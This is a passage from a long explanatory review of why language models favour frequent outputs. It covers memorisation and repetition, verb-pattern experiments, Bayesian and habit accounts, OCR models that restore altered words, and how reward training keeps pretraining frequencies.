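A large model that had read many paraphrases of the biographies recalled details from a name alone better than one that had read exact copies, at least when there were many copies.

The researchers also inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models on each. For the same number of copies, memory was generally weaker in the models trained on the larger corpus. A text's share of the corpus therefore predicts memory better than the number of copies does.

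This result supports habit theory less than it first appears to, because the theory depends on a response's share of the choices made in the same situation. Adding 400 billion tokens of unrelated web text hardly changes what follows the opening of a particular biography, so the habit rule predicts almost no dilution. Forgetting may explain the result better. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and about once every 2 billion in the larger one, so the model has five times as long to forget it between copies.

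Timing had a large effect of its own. In another set of models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the inserted texts appeared in only one part of the run. The finished model hadn't memorised them if they appeared only in the first quarter. If they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout the run. The copies were equally concentrated in both cases, so the difference must come from when they appeared in training.

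### When one form competes with another

Most of these experiments add text that the model is later supposed to reproduce. Repetition can explain why a model answers 30 when there are 29 letters only if it also strengthens one response at the expense of another.

English verbs provide a test. People say "gave the library the books" and "gave the books to the library", but with "donate" they nearly always use the second pattern. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how strongly models prefer a verb's conventional pattern. They subtracted the average surprisal (−log₂ of a word's probability) of words in the conventional sentence from that of words in the unconventional one. A one-bit preference means words in the unconventional sentence are about half as probable on average.

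Across verbs, this preference correlated more strongly with how dominant the conventional pattern was in ordinary text (partial correlation 0.72) than with the verb's total frequency (0.24). The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences per condition, changing how often ten verbs appeared in each pattern. They repeated this with five random seeds.

Tripling the conventional form raised the preference by 0.73 bits per word. Tripling the unconventional form lowered it by only 0.29, and making the two forms equally common lowered it by 0.43.

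A rule in which responses compete might produce this asymmetry. Under next-word training, the average pull on a response is its share of the training text minus the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a verb is used conventionally 80% of the time. Tripling the conventional uses changes the ratio from 80:20 to 240:20, which raises the conventional share to 92%. Tripling the unconventional uses instead changes the ratio to 80:60, which lowers the conventional share to 57%.

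| Fine-tuning text | Conventional share in this example | Pull if the model starts at 0.80 | Pull if the model starts at 0.67 | Change that Guo and colleagues found (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional form tripled | 0.92 | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.73 |
| Unconventional form tripled | 0.57 | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Forms equally common | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.43 |

If the model's starting probability for the conventional form matches ordinary usage, competition predicts the opposite of the observed asymmetry, because the form is already dominant and its probability has little room to rise. If the starting probability is 0.67, which is lower than in ordinary usage, the pulls are roughly proportional to the observed changes. But the only support for 0.67 is that it fits these results, so competition can produce the asymmetry but doesn't predict it.

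Guo and colleagues think that established forms actively inhibit their rivals. They acknowledge that the extra conventional sentences may instead have reinforced a pattern that pretraining had already made dominant, while the unconventional ones had to overcome it. But a learning rule driven by prediction error makes an already dominant pattern harder to strengthen.

The results for the control verbs are another reason for doubt. The researchers describe the training data for these verbs as balanced, and the preference for the conventional form barely changed (+0.03). If "balanced" means equal numbers of both forms, the preference should have shifted about as much as it did for the verbs in the equal condition, which started with a similar preference.

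The evidence for relative frequency is more convincing than the evidence for the asymmetry. Changes in preference correlated more strongly with changes in the ratio of the two forms (r = 0.84) than with changes in raw frequency (r = 0.41). This agrees with habit theory's prediction about share.

### Does the effect level off?

Habit theory predicts that strength rises with repetition and then levels off. Studies of existing models instead report log-linear relationships, in which each doubling of repetitions adds the same amount. For BLOOM-176B, a 30-point rise over a thousandfold increase in documents is about 3 points per doubling. The following table shows the strength the habit rule predicts when each repetition closes 1% of the remaining gap.

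| Repetitions | Habit strength | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.22 | |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Between 50 and 200 repetitions, the habit curve is hard to tell from a log-linear one, but over a wider range they differ. For any small learning rate, a habit goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength over about a 22-fold increase in repetitions. The rise that Kandpal and colleagues found covers a thousandfold increase, and the one that Carlini and colleagues found covers about a 450-fold increase, so a single habit curve is too steep to fit either.

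Those results are averages over many items, though. A catchy phrase might need 5 repetitions and a string of random digits 500. Even if each item follows its own steep curve, the average can rise slowly, by almost the same amount each time the number of repetitions doubles. So a log-linear average neither refutes nor supports the habit rule.

The choice of measure also affects the shape of the relationship between repetition and output strength. Carlini and colleagues counted a passage only if the model got 50 tokens in a row right. If each token were independently correct 95% of the time, the model would reproduce about 8% of passages, compared with about 61% if each were correct 99% of the time. A small change in the strength of individual outputs can therefore look like a large change in memory. Similarly, for Wikipedia passages, Wei and colleagues detected an effect at 4 copies when they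 measured probabilities, but only from 16 copies when they tested for exact reproduction.

On one measure, the relationship reverses. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models trained with a particular example to models trained without it. Among examples that occur often, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (r = −0.39), because leaving out one example makes little difference when the model is still trained on many others like it. This result agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that the first exposure has the largest effect. But it doesn't favour the habit curve over the log-linear one, because on both curves each additional copy eventually adds less than the one before.

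A plateau can also come from limited storage capacity, which habit theory doesn't include. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on synthetic facts, presenting each one 1,000 times. No model stored more than 2.3 bits of knowledge per parameter, and a model with 100 million parameters would be enough to store about 180 million bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models. Once a model is full, further repetition can strengthen one fact only by using capacity that stored something else. The habit rule has no such limit because each situation has its own record.

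### Count, share or recency?

None of these experiments compares all three predictors in the same model, but exposure count is the weaker predictor whenever it is compared with one of the others. The same number of exposures had different effects in corpora of different sizes and at different points in training. In the verb study, the ratio between the two forms predicted changes better than raw frequency did.

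In experiments that confined every copy of the inserted texts to one part of training, recency had the most dramatic effect, since it could determine whether a model remembered the texts at all. In an ordinary corpus in random order, common and rare items are both spread over the whole run, so recency explains less of the difference between them, and an item's share of the text is probably the better predictor. A single number such as 30 appears so often that the model's last exposure to it is always recent.

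A share that gives more weight to recent occasions would explain most of these findings, and habit strength is a share of this kind. But a habit weakens when the animal does something else in the same situation, as when a rat stops pressing a lever and does something else in the same box, whereas a model can lose a fact while being trained on unrelated text. It can lose a fact about Dante, for example, during training on text about football.

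## Is favouring frequent outputs a habit or reasonable guessing?

Favouring frequent outputs could be both a habit and reasonable guessing. When a model decodes a message imperfectly, leaning towards common words makes sense, and the model may have acquired this tendency much as an animal acquires a habit. Habit could also explain why a model gives a common answer despite clear evidence for an unusual one, whereas reasonable guessing would not. Some models do replace odd words with common ones when copying clearly printed text, but others don't, and in one system the problem nearly disappeared when the model received a more detailed image.

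### Why a good guesser favours common words

McCoy and colleagues derive the effect of output probability from Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior expectations. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here the prior, P(output), is the output probability. The likelihood, P(input | output), is how probable this input would be if that output were the right answer.

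In a deterministic task, the likelihood should be enough to determine the answer. Rot-13 always turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja", so "bjy" has a likelihood of zero if the word was "own", and zero times any prior is zero. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will in effect give "own" a small likelihood, so the prior can influence its answer.

The calculation is easier with odds, because the final odds are the prior odds multiplied by the odds from the evidence. Suppose "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their ...?"

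| Decoding evidence for "owl" | Final odds | Probability of "own" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "own" | 91% |
| 1,000 to 1 | even | 50% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 for "owl" | 1% |

McCoy and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so in the first row a model would write "own" every time, not 91% of the time.

Whether this guess is reasonable depends on where the messages come from. If they contained "own" 1,000 times as often as "owl", a decoder with evidence favouring "owl" by only 100 to 1 would make the fewest mistakes by always answering "own". But in the experiment with altered sentences, the researchers put an implausible word into every message, so expectations based on ordinary English were badly wrong.

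McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve and expect its behaviour to resemble a good solution. They don't claim that the model computes a likelihood and a prior. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian analysis can be useful even for a system that is only roughly Bayesian. GPT-4 is at best roughly Bayesian, since its probability estimates for related events systematically break the rules of probability, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1.

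### Are common words just better practised?

A simpler explanation, which McCoy and colleagues also discuss, is that the model has had more practice with the coded forms of common words. It has probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than that of "emit", so it may convert "time" more accurately. On this practice account, the model is better at computing common answers but doesn't prefer them.

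Practice of this kind should matter only when a task depends on knowledge about particular items, such as birthdays. Uncertainty about the answer is much more common, because networks rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that output probability would matter more than input probability.

The practice account fits some of the results well. GPT-4 encoded likely sentences in rot-13 more accurately than unlikely ones, and a preference for ordinary English couldn't have helped because the correct answers all looked like gibberish. The account explains the results for reversing word order less well. That task requires no special knowledge about each word, yet GPT-4 did far better when the answer was a normal sentence.

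### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgments, offers a way to separate better practice from a preference. Imagine a test in which half the messages contain "own" and half contain "owl", and the decoder must choose between the two. Let H be the proportion of "own" messages that it decodes as "own", and FA the proportion of "owl" messages that it wrongly decodes as "own". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

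d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the decoder tells the two words apart. The criterion, c, measures its bias, and in this example a negative c means the decoder is biased towards "own".

| Invented decoder | "own" decoded as "own" | "owl" decoded as "own" | d′ | c |
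|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the common word | 98% | 59% | 1.83 | −1.14 |
| No preference | 82% | 18% | 1.83 | 0 |
| No preference, more practice | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |

The decoders in the top two rows distinguish the words equally well, even though the first gets only 41% of "owl" messages right and the second gets 82%. Accuracy on "owl" alone is therefore a misleading way to compare them.

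The criterion can also show whether a preference is reasonable. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a criterion c is optimal when the prior odds are exp(−c × d′). For the decoder in the top row, these odds are about 8, so it answers as if "own" were eight times as common as "owl". The preference is optimal if the messages really have that ratio, but if the two words are equally common, it lowers overall accuracy from 82% to about 70%.

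McCoy and colleagues report accuracy, not d′ and c, but the regularised errors in their rot-13 experiment look like bias, since a lack of practice at decoding "owl" shouldn't alone make the model more likely to produce a real word than a non-word. The practice account could be extended to explain these errors, however. A model that has memorised "bja" as the code for "own" might also decode the similar "bjy" as "own", so practice on one word would cause errors on words with similar codes.

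Another sign of bias comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that models tend to be right when a frequency cue agrees with the correct answer, and are more likely to be wrong when the cue is weak or points the other way. Fine-tuning on the task strengthened this pattern, although the extra training should have made the models better at the task.

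Estimating a model's prior from its answers also requires knowing how it turns probabilities into answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines a method that infers priors from a long chain of a model's own responses. The method assumes that the model answers at random in proportion to its beliefs. But some models gave nearly the same answer every time, even at temperatures above zero, and for them the method can produce a "false prior".

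### A habit can be a prior

So far, a prior has sounded like the rational alternative to a habit. But some models of habit define a habit as a prior. The grid-task model of Legler and colleagues, which comes from earlier work by Schwöbel and colleagues, has the same form as the decoding formula:

P(action | reward) ∝ P(reward | action) × P(action)

The reward term takes the place of the likelihood, and past choices supply the prior.

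*Everything is connected*, a paper on delusions, describes a simple version of the counting. Each action starts with a count that rises by one every time the agent chooses it, whether or not the outcome was good. Suppose two actions each start at 1. After nine choices of the first, its prior probability is 10/11, or 91%. If both had started at 100, it would be 109/209, or 52%. The paper calls high starting counts "habit resistance" because they make each new repetition change the probability less.

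On this view, Bayes' rule explains why a system with uncertain evidence should favour a common output, while habit theory explains how the system came to favour it. A postal worker who reads a smudged "Lon—n" as "London" is guessing sensibly, and the guess comes readily because they have sorted thousands of letters to London. Similarly, next-word training can give a model its prior through a value-free rule, and the model can then use that prior sensibly.

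Habits themselves may be sensible. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* describes two proposed reasons they arise. One is that a system relying on past experience eventually becomes less uncertain than one that plans ahead. The other is that habits save computation or attention.

The two priors still differ, since a decoder's prior concerns how often messages contain "own", while a habit's prior concerns how often the responder has written it. Pretraining rarely separates the two frequencies, because a model learns to write the same text that it learns to expect.

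A prompt can separate habit from reasonable guessing, because it can change what the model should expect without changing how often it has produced each answer in training. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested something similar by asking models whether a German text was by a person or an AI and telling them how common AI texts were. If the stated share of AI texts rises from 50% to 90%, an ideal guesser should multiply its odds on "AI" by 9. Models with only pretraining shifted their odds by less than this, and most models with later training shifted them by more. Their responses therefore weren't fixed, though neither group followed Bayes' rule exactly. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the pull of "own", because it didn't compare common answers with rare ones.

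Evidence from people also suggests that habits can act like priors. In the study by Wagner and colleagues, people started out biased towards the practised response when habit and goal agreed, much as a prior favours an answer before there is any evidence.

Habit and reasonable guessing are harder to tell apart if a habit combines with evidence by multiplication, because strong evidence would then overcome the habit just as it overcomes a reasonable expectation. The best evidence for something less reasonable than guessing would be a model wrongly producing a common word even when the input leaves almost no doubt about the right one.

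### Do common words intrude when a model copies clear text?

A model asked to repeat "a bridge of their owl" should have little need to guess, because the word "owl" is in the prompt. But McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2023) in which models asked to repeat a sentence with a typing mistake often corrected the mistake. This might be a habit, but it might also be an attempt to give users what they probably want.

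*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones, such as the letter "b" 300 times in a row. Low probability alone therefore doesn't prevent newer models from copying text accurately. But random strings are an incomplete test, because they have no similar, more common string that a model might write instead, as it might write "own" for "owl".

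Copying can also fail for reasons unrelated to common words. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), accuracy fell as more of a repeated pattern remained intact. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) attributes errors in long outputs to small slips that accumulate. So a useful copying test must check whether the wrong word is more common than the right one, not just count mistakes.

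#### Reading words from images

The closest recent test uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 documents in English, Chinese and Korean. In the English documents, they scrambled the letters of some words, swapped letters for lookalikes in others, and replaced others with random strings. They then printed the altered text clearly and asked 15 systems to transcribe it.

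Many of the models restored the original words. olmOCR, a model specialised in reading documents, misread only about 5% of the scrambled English words, but 59% of those errors were restorations, so it restored roughly 3% of the words. Two traditional systems that recognise characters without a language model restored none. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, also restored none, so training on ordinary text evidently doesn't make this kind of error inevitable.

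Lee and colleagues then highlighted one word in each of 500 English documents and asked a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read just that word. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases with scrambled letters and 6.0% with lookalike letters, but never when the word was replaced by a random string. It restored scrambled words of four to six letters most often, and never restored those of eight letters or more.

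Some of the model's layers give more attention to altered words, and the researchers conclude from this that the model detects the alteration but fails to act on it. But extra attention doesn't show that the model identified the letters correctly. In 19 of the 20 cases where the model restored a scrambled word, the word's internal representation was among the quarter that had moved least from that of the original. The model may not have clearly distinguished these words from the originals. If so, the errors could be reasonable guesses from poor evidence, even though a person could read the text easily.

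#### Does better evidence weaken the preference?

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, varied the quality of the evidence directly. They tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses an image of a page into a small number of visual tokens, in three modes, of which Tiny uses the fewest tokens and Base the most. They replaced important words on 112 pages with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and also tested pages of random letters.

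| Mode | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88% | 77% | 20% |
| Small | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Base | 98% | 97% | 62% |

Absurd words lowered transcription precision by about 11 percentage points in Tiny mode but by less than 1 in Base mode. In one example, the model read "Squeaker" as "Square". Bayes' rule predicts the smaller drop in Base mode, because the prior should matter less when the evidence is better. A habit that works as a prior would produce the same pattern, but a habit that ignored the evidence would not.

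Random letters were still difficult in Base mode, so even the most detailed image may have left some uncertainty. The model also had little practice writing random letters, which could lower its score even if it had no preference for common words.

*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) finds a similar interaction: the gap between coherent and scrambled text widens as the image gets worse. But the size of the problem depends heavily on the test. In that study, DeepSeek-OCR 2 recovered only about 6% of altered words on an average page, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the same model made errors on about 6% of scrambled words.

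*LinguDistill* (2026) changes the prior instead of the evidence. Its training method strengthens a small vision-language model's knowledge of language. The resulting model failed on 11 of 50 items in a test of reading non-words, while the version without this training failed on 4. For instance, it read "PEAEC" as "peace". The numbers are small, but the direction of the errors suggests a stronger prior can override what is on the page.

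Unlikely word order seems to cause less trouble than unlikely spelling. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), vision-language models transcribed Greek and Arabic pages whose words were in the wrong order. The median increase in errors was at most 0.62 percentage points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. The words themselves were normal, so the models could apparently read them one by one without restoring the usual order. GPT-4 had much more trouble with scrambled word order when it had to reverse a sentence, perhaps because it had to work out the order itself.

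### Can a model have the right answer and not give it?

A model may have the evidence for the right answer and still give a wrong one. Researchers can check for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. Laubrock used probes to test whether models represented the truth of statements with and without a "not". The probes were almost perfectly accurate for every model, yet several models with only pretraining gave answers that didn't reflect this information.

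The same method could help with "owl" and "own". If a probe could reliably detect, just before the model wrote "own", that the message contained "owl", uncertainty would be a less convincing explanation of the error. It would still be possible, because a probe may detect information the rest of the network can't use. A simpler test would be to ask the model whether the message mentions a bird. A model that answers yes and still writes "own" must have extracted some of the relevant information, although the new question gives it a second chance to decode the message.

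Laubrock's results show that such gaps between internal information and answers exist, but not that common words cause them. Reward models, which are trained to score other models' outputs, provide more direct evidence of a preference for common words without decoding. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined the scores that ten reward models gave to single tokens as answers to questions about the best, greatest or worst thing. All ten gave significantly higher scores to more common words for "best", as did eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst".

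Common words also tend to be more positive, which could explain high scores for "best". After the researchers controlled for this, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suggest that the preference carries over from pretraining and compare it to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered often. The task involved no coded message or blurred image, so poor decoding can't explain the preference. But the questions had no single correct answer, so the results don't show models choosing a common answer over one better supported by the information they had.

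## Do reward training and longer reasoning remove the effect?

Reward training and longer reasoning greatly raise accuracy but don't reliably remove the effect. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, did almost as well on rare kinds of tasks as on common ones, yet it still decoded likely sentences much more accurately than unlikely ones. Reward can overcome a preference from pretraining if the reward is strong enough and the model gives the right answer often enough to be rewarded for it.

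### A model trained to reason

o1-preview writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, a form of reward training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it four of their earlier tasks. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. GPT-4 had scored 13% and 51% in 2023, so accuracy rose a lot without the gap getting any smaller.

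OpenAI hides o1's chain of reasoning from users but reports how many tokens it contains. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. These counts can reveal difficulty that accuracy doesn't, much as response times do in experiments with people.

Task frequency affected o1 less than earlier models. o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed 100% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, where GPT-4 had managed 76% and 3%. But scores this high leave no room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They used sorting lists in which every word began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, and less likely sentences in the cipher task. o1 then did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse, and better with a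 shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where accuracy was nearly equal. Token use hardly differed between versions of the other three tasks.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the effect persists. Any system trained to predict text may be biased towards producing likely text, including in its reasoning. And if o1 in effect selects between several lines of reasoning, it may tend to select those that lead to ordinary-looking answers.

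The study doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because o1 also reasons longer than GPT-4 before answering and may have started from a different pretrained model. Any of these differences could explain its higher scores.

### Reasoning in steps without that training

Prompting can also make models reason in steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, which had received other later training but not the kind that taught o1 to reason at length. The researchers encoded seven-letter strings ranging from common words, such as "mariner", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". They prompted each model to decode one letter at a time, writing each letter down, and then give the whole string.

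GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly and averaged 32% when it wrote out the steps. Accuracy fell back to about the level of direct answers when the prompt told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could follow the procedure.

The probability of the answer still made a large difference. The researchers compared GPT-4's final answers with the letters it had just written. The table gives the results for 100 strings of each kind.

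| Cipher and correct answer | All letters correct in the steps | Final answer correct | Letters correct but final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13, likely | 16 | 70 | 1 |
| Shift of 13, unlikely | 16 | 26 | 9 |
| Shift of 4, likely | 26 | 53 | 7 |
| Shift of 4, unlikely | 21 | 8 | 14 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got all the letters right equally often for likely and unlikely strings, so the whole 44-point gap between them arose when it turned the letters into a final answer. With a shift of 4, it worked out the letters of 21 unlikely strings correctly but gave a different final answer for 14 of them, although it only had to join the letters together. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) contains a similar example from GPT-4o, which had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o reasoned correctly but answered "ranker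 zlmqwe", replacing the nonsense word "rakibo" with a real word.

The evidence that habit seems to override here was not that clear, because at least 74 of every 100 chains contained a wrong letter. A good guesser would therefore distrust the letters. Across all four rows of the table, joining the letters would have given 79 correct answers out of 400, whereas GPT-4's final answers were correct 157 times. Departing from the letters thus roughly doubled its accuracy, even though half of the answers were unlikely strings. These two ciphers may be unusually favourable, since Prabhakar and colleagues report that across all shifts, final answers were generally less accurate than the joined letters. They also suggest that for a shift of 13, GPT-4 could also decode words from memory, which would help it recover from wrong letters.

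Step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy but doesn't remove the effect, and the results for o1 suggest that adding reward training doesn't either. To isolate what reward training contributes, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after it while keeping the amount of reasoning fixed.

### Newer reasoning models

Tests on later reasoning models are less direct. *CipherBank* (2025), which includes such models, finds that models generally decrypt familiar text, such as lines from Shakespeare, better than the kind of private data people encrypt. The paper attributes this to expectations about language. But besides being less probable, private data likely differs from Shakespeare in other ways, such as how many names and numbers it contains.

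*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares the Caesar cipher with Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Atbash is about as simple but less common in pretraining text. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, which suggests that reasoning helps most with unfamiliar versions of a task. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model of this kind, did better still.

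Better instructions can have a similar effect. Instructions generated with the method in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved accuracy most on the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. Some errors on rare shifts may therefore come from an incomplete procedure rather than a competing response.

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that repeats the o1 comparison on the strongest current models. Such a study would probably need to use harder tasks or compare token counts, because accuracy on the original tasks may be too close to 100% to show a difference.

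### What a penalised reward leaves behind

There is a mathematical reason to expect reward training to leave traces of earlier frequencies. Developers often don't want a model to lose what it learned in pretraining, so they add a penalty for moving away from the old model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × average of log(new probability ÷ old probability)

where both averages are over the new model's answers. Here β is the weight on the penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the softmax rule.

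Moving a little probability towards an answer gains that answer's reward but adds to the penalty. At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would still help. This requires reward − β × log(new ÷ old) to be equal for all answers, which gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces a result of the same form to control theory work from 2005 and 2007.

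For two answers, the formula multiplies the old odds by exp(reward gap ÷ β). Suppose a model favours a wrong answer by 99 to 1, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 while the wrong one earns 0. If β is 0.5, the right answer's odds are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, which still leaves the wrong answer favoured by 13 to 1. If β is 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the right answer becomes favoured by 222 to 1.

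| β | Final probability of a right answer that started at 1% | Final probability of a right answer that started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

Both answers earn the same reward, but unless the penalty is weak, the one that was more probable before training is still much more probable afterwards. If two answers to the same question earn equal rewards, the odds between them don't change, whatever β is. A question about the number of letters in a list has only one correct answer, but a model can usually word it or work it out in several ways, and the formula preserves their relative odds.

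The formula multiplies a prior by a reward term, as the habit model of Legler and colleagues does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that resembles the arbiter of Miller and colleagues, and β determines how much weight the old tendency gets. But habit strength keeps changing as the animal acts, while the old model usually stays fixed as a reference.

#### Little or no penalty

Much current reward training uses a tiny penalty or none. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that most practical methods include such a penalty, but its weight can be very small. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) used a weight of 0.001 in some experiments and got similar performance with no penalty. At 0.001, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by exp(1,000), which would override any preference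 from pretraining.

So the penalty can't be the main reason that frequency effects survive in models trained this way. But the formula describes the best possible result, and real training may fall well short of it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β, training tends to collapse onto a few valid outputs, because a network can more easily learn to produce one valid output than the full range. The formula also applies only to the questions used in training. If o1's training didn't include decoding improbable sentences, its accuracy on them depended on how well it generalised from other problems.

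### Answers too rare to earn a reward

In most reward training, a model can get a reward only for an answer it produces. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in 64 tries is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%. For an answer with a probability of 0.1, the chance is more than 99%. Pretraining can therefore determine which answers reward training has a chance to strengthen.

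GRPO, a widely used training method, makes this limit especially clear. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all the answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. But when a rare right answer does occur, it is strongly reinforced. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for each right answer when half of them are right.

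A model can also miss a rare correct answer when it is learning from a more common one. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how likely this is. Let μ be the total probability of all correct answers, τ the probability of a rare kind of correct answer, and N the size of the group. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but no example of the rare kind is

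(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For instance, if 30% of a model's solutions are correct and 1% are correct by an unusual method, the chance that a group lacks the unusual method and the model still learns from it is 41% for groups of 2, 87% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and under 1% for groups of 512. The model often learns nothing from very small groups, because the answers are all right or all wrong, and very large groups nearly always include the unusual method.

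The rare method may then lose probability even as overall accuracy rises. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a choice among 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but with medium-sized groups it concentrated on a few of them. They then reduced the weight of groups in which most answers were right. With this change and groups of 8, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.3% of maths problems at least once in 256 tries, compared with 64.1% without it.

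Reward training also creates the self-reinforcing loop that pretraining lacks, because a common output has more chances to be rewarded. Unlike a habit, the output becomes more likely only if it is rewarded.

### Does reward amplify what was already common?

Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so they controlled all the pretraining text. They mixed general mathematical text with sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM contained short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 contained programs in a different style, and a third set contained solutions in ordinary language. The models were then trained on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the format. In nearly every run, the model soon came to use mostly one format.

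The format that came to dominate was usually the one in which the model had been most accurate, but not always. One model, which had four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in its pretraining text, initially used that dataset's format for 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM format for 28%. It switched to TinyGSM, the more accurate format, during its first pass through the problems. Another model, with eight copies, started with a similar mix and was also more accurate with TinyGSM, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model.

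Doubling the repetitions apparently changed which format became dominant, against the direction of the reward. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a strong habit, although it is a comparison of two mixtures and the researchers describe it as a failure case. The result is also puzzling because the two models used the formats in similar proportions before reward training. The extra repetition must have changed something that those proportions didn't reveal.

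Frequency doesn't explain all the results. A larger model (1 billion parameters) settled on ordinary language, even though that was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. A stronger penalty preserved some of the losing formats, as the formula predicts, and final accuracy was about the same.

Other studies disagree about whether reward training mostly selects from what a model can already do:

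- Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models before and after reward training. More questions lost a verified correct solution than gained one, within the number of tries allowed.
- In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's prediction error after pretraining predicted how well it played after reward training. Reward training could also strengthen wrong moves in harder positions.
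- *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models can build new strategies by combining simple steps. What mattered was whether the pretraining text arranged those steps in useful local patterns. A control model that had encountered the steps about as often overall, but without the patterns, did not develop the strategies in the same way.

The last result is the hardest to explain by frequency alone, because the two models had similar amounts of practice with each step. But value-free habit theory ties responses to situations, so it allows for some influence of local patterns. A step that often follows a particular state of a problem gets more practice in that situation, even if its total count stays the same.

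#### Rewards that favour ordinary text

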